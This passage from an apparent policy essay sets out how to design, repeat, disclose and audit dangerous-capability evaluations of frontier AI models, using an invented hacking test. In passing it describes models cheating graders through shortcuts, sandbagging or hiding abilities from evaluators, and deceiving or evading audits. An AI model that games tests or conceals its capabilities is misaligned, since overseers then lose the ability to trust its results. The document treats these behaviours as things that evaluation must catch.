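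A finding should also have an expiry date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that conclusions lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop being true. In the hacking case, the finding might lapse after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or someone publishes a much better harness.

The last step is for another team to repeat part of the work. What it should repeat depends on which error is most worrying.

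| What the second team does | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Regrades the same transcripts | Grading errors |
| Reruns the challenges with the same harness | Luck and faults in the set-up |
| Reruns the challenges with its own harness | Weak elicitation |
| Writes new challenges for the same claim | Contamination and unrepresentative tasks |

In the example plan, a second team uses its own harness on 60 of the 160 challenges, chosen at random, without seeing the first team's results. The third condition is that the second team must not do significantly better on those challenges than the first.

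### One score, two conclusions

Suppose the model solves 40 of the 160 challenges, or 25%. Whether that supports "below threshold" depends on what else the team found. The table shows two possible sets of findings.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved after review | 40 of 160 | 40 of 160 |
| Unresolved because of refusals | 0 | 24 |
| Solved within the first five runs | 39 | 31 |
| First team's score on the repeated challenges | 15 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
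| Second team's score on the same challenges | 16 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Top of the interval, counting unresolved as solved | 32% | 48% |
| Verdict | Below threshold | Cannot rule out |

In case 1, the developer supplied a version of the model without safeguards, and it refused nothing. The automatic score was 44. Reviewers removed six successes that used shortcuts and added two from challenges with a broken scoring program. The last five runs added only one success, and the second team did about as well as the first. All three conditions hold, so the team reports "below threshold", along with the exact claim, the 35% line, the expiry date and the routes to harm it did not test.

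In case 2, the developer left some safeguards on, and the model refused all ten runs on each of 24 challenges. Counting those challenges as solved gives 64 out of 160, well over the limit of 44. Leaving them out would not support the claim either, because the score would be 40 out of 136 and the top of its interval would be about 38%.

The other two conditions are not met either. The last five runs added nine successes, or nearly six percentage points. The second team solved ten challenges that the first had failed, and failed only one that the first had solved. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the first team probably under-elicited the model.

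A finding of "cannot rule out" leaves open whether the model is dangerous. The developer could release it with stronger safeguards, or get a better answer by retesting it with the safeguards off, the second team's harness and new challenges. The first result stays in the record whatever the retest shows. A system card that reported only "25%, against 40% for apprentices" would have read the same in both cases.

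### What existing standards require

Four recent documents cover parts of this protocol, and all are voluntary. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook advises outside evaluators, who test OpenAI's own models. Angulo and colleagues' August 2026 disclosure form has four fields to accompany any published score. The International Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued its guidance in July 2026. The table compares the steps and disclosures these documents recommend.

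| Step | STREAM checklist | OpenAI playbook | Angulo and colleagues' form | International Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Yes, with the threat model | Yes | No | Yes |
| State what result would rule danger in or out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fix the plan in advance | Report whether preregistered | Only harnesses for comparisons | Only some choices | Yes |
| Describe elicitation | Yes | Yes, including cost | Yes | Yes, including discarded settings |
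| Check for contamination | No | Yes | Yes, by type | Yes |
| Compare model graders with people | Report whether done | No | No | Yes |
| Review transcripts | No | Yes | For answers found during a test | Yes |
| Report statistical uncertainty | Yes | No | For subgroups | Yes |
| Have another team repeat the test | No | No | No | No |

All four cover elicitation, so the many published reports that describe it incompletely are harder to excuse. None requires a second team to repeat the evaluation, although several of their rules would make a repeat easier. Only STREAM has an item on what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It also covers matters the others omit, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

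The differences partly reflect different purposes. STREAM sets standards for reporting, not the tests themselves, so a poor test could score well if its developer described it fully. The playbook sorts claims into capability, comparison and safeguard claims, and specifies a suitable harness for each. If a score is still rising at the largest feasible budget, OpenAI wants the report to call it a lower bound.

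The disclosure form covers contamination in the most detail. Evaluators mark each of five types of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. If they mark "unknown", they should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the answer is confidential. In the hacking example, an outside team could honestly write "unknown" for whether similar challenges were in the training data, but not for whether the model found a solution file, because the team has the transcripts. The form doesn't cover attempts to deceive the scorer, which Angulo and colleagues say need a separate record.

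The International Network gives the fullest advice on method, but its guidance covers automated tests of models, mostly with multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It excludes attacks on safeguards, propensity tests, uplift trials, the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, such as the invented hacking test, although the Network says many of its practices apply to agents too. STREAM doesn't formally cover the hacking test either, though McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. An evaluator of hacking agents currently has to assemble a protocol from several documents, none of which was designed for the whole evaluation.

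### Access for different claims

Evaluators also need enough access to carry out the protocol. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The paper combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
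|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training; filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning and the probabilities behind its outputs | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Its internal signals and full control of fine-tuning | Full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed training data | More than 20 |

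Evaluators have often had much less time than this. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can give. The levels cover the company's practices as well as its models. The costs are rough estimates.

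| Level | Duration | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sampled areas; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

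In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the two higher levels might be ready during 2027 if developers and funders invested heavily.

Evaluators need the least access to support a claim that a model can do something dangerous. Once they have verified that an exploit written by the model works, they don't need to see its internal signals to know that it can write one. AL1 is also enough for the invented claim about novices, who can use the model only through the developer's servers. If criminals could download or steal the model, they could fine-tune it, so evaluators would need to fine-tune it too, which requires AL2.

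It takes more evidence to support a claim that a model isn't hiding an ability. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes deeper access necessary, including access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues agree that such access has been the most useful for finding hidden behaviour in open models, but they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. So AL3 would give evaluators more ways to look for hidden abilities, but it wouldn't guarantee that they could tell whether a model has any.

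Access to one model, however extensive, cannot support a claim about a whole company. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 conclusion, in which auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Concluding that the company has no undisclosed major training runs would require AAL-3. Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident arose during development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

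### Why access is not enough

Access lets evaluators gather evidence, but it isn't evidence itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators see their operations. Suppose an evaluator spends a week with full access to a model's internals, tries a dozen unplanned techniques and finds nothing alarming. If the evaluator neither stated a claim to test nor checked whether the techniques could detect a hidden ability, the result is weak evidence that the ability is absent. An evaluator with AL1 access who followed the protocol above could report a narrower but much better supported finding.

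The kinds of access also depend on one another. Charnock and colleagues point out that hundreds of pages of information help evaluators little if they have only a few days to use them. Extra information can't replace access to the model either, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from a model's answers, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

Wider access creates security risks. Evaluators who can see output probabilities may work out a model's size and design. Records of fine-tuning or of weaknesses in filters could help attackers if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a real attack. At AL3, someone might reconstruct parts of the model.

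Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing temporary accounts, logging what evaluators do and showing the most sensitive documents only on site. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is already feasible, which seems reasonable, since developers have already offered most of its parts to somebody. AL3 is harder to justify as a routine requirement. It makes most sense when a release depends on a claim that shallower access can't support, such as that the model isn't sandbagging.

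Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since running a private test on a developer's servers can reveal the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats protecting the developer's model and protecting the evaluator's test as a single problem. A secure computing environment could let the evaluator run the test without either party seeing the other's material. Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this kind in August 2026, which uses cryptographically secure environments, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI had earlier tried another system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

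### Legal duties

The rules in force are less specific than the protocol. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. It leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

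The Code comes closest to requiring parts of the protocol. The International Network notes that one of the Code's appendices requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, meaning that the result must reflect what the evaluators say it does, hold outside the test and come out the same when someone repeats the work. Charnock and colleagues read the same appendix as giving outside evaluators at least 20 working days for most tests. They also think AL1 is the least access a signatory can offer, but the Code requires only "appropriate" access, and they accept that others may interpret it differently.

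California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far they used outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and hazardous details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and the law as passed doesn't require an outside audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

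New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law requires developers to grade blind or have a second team repeat their tests.

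Other arrangements are promises or proposals. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the US accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could adopt a common protocol, but the companies would have to give it enough independence to report a result they disliked.

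### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Computing is a minor cost in the invented example. The final test takes 1,600 runs at $10 each, or $16,000, and the second team's 600 runs cost another $6,000. The apprentices, the specialist graders and the people who write 200 new challenges would cost far more. The total would probably still be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but it would be a significant expense for a small evaluation group that has to raise the money itself.

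Evaluators can save money by not running the full protocol every time. The French national institute for AI evaluation recommends first asking what decision the test will inform and what result would change it, as summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators can then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those show signs of danger. This works only if the light tests are sensitive enough, so evaluators need to decide cautiously, and in advance, which results will trigger deeper testing.

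Delay is harder to avoid. The developer may change the model during those twenty working days, leaving the evaluators with a careful finding about a version that nobody will use. They can confirm which version they tested and rerun a small, planned part of the test on the final one. If the final version's score is higher by more than chance would explain, the earlier finding no longer holds. Starting earlier in development and keeping the harness and graders ready between releases would also help.

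Repeating a test exposes its contents to more people and possibly to another developer's servers. The second team can use a random subset of the challenges, as in the example, so that a leak doesn't spoil all of them. Evaluators also need to retire challenges after a few uses, so they have to keep writing new ones.

A team can also follow a detailed protocol without making its finding more trustworthy. It could "validate" its grader on 20 easy transcripts, or preregister a threshold so high that no model would reach it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors. A simpler safeguard is to have someone outside the team review the plan before testing and ask what result would make the developer delay the release. If no result would, the team shouldn't present the test as evidence for the decision.

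Compliance can also be hard to judge, as the disagreements in Angulo and colleagues' audit showed. Filling in the form should be easier, because evaluators know what they did. But nobody has tested whether they fill it in accurately or readers understand it.

### Evidence that protocols reduce error

Nobody has published a trial comparing safety evaluations done with and without a full protocol, so the evidence concerns single steps. Human review roughly halved METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 by removing successes that came from cheating. The Gujarat trial supports back-checks, but only as part of a package of changes. McCaslin and colleagues point to reporting standards in medicine and preregistration in the social sciences, but researchers in those fields don't test products that change every few months.

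Researchers could test a protocol with password-locked models, whose true abilities they know. They could give the same models to 20 evaluation teams, with half following the protocol and half working as usual. They would then compare how often each group wrongly reported "below threshold". Some of the models should be truly weak. Otherwise, a protocol that led teams to report "cannot rule out" for every model would make no errors in the test, even though it would be useless.
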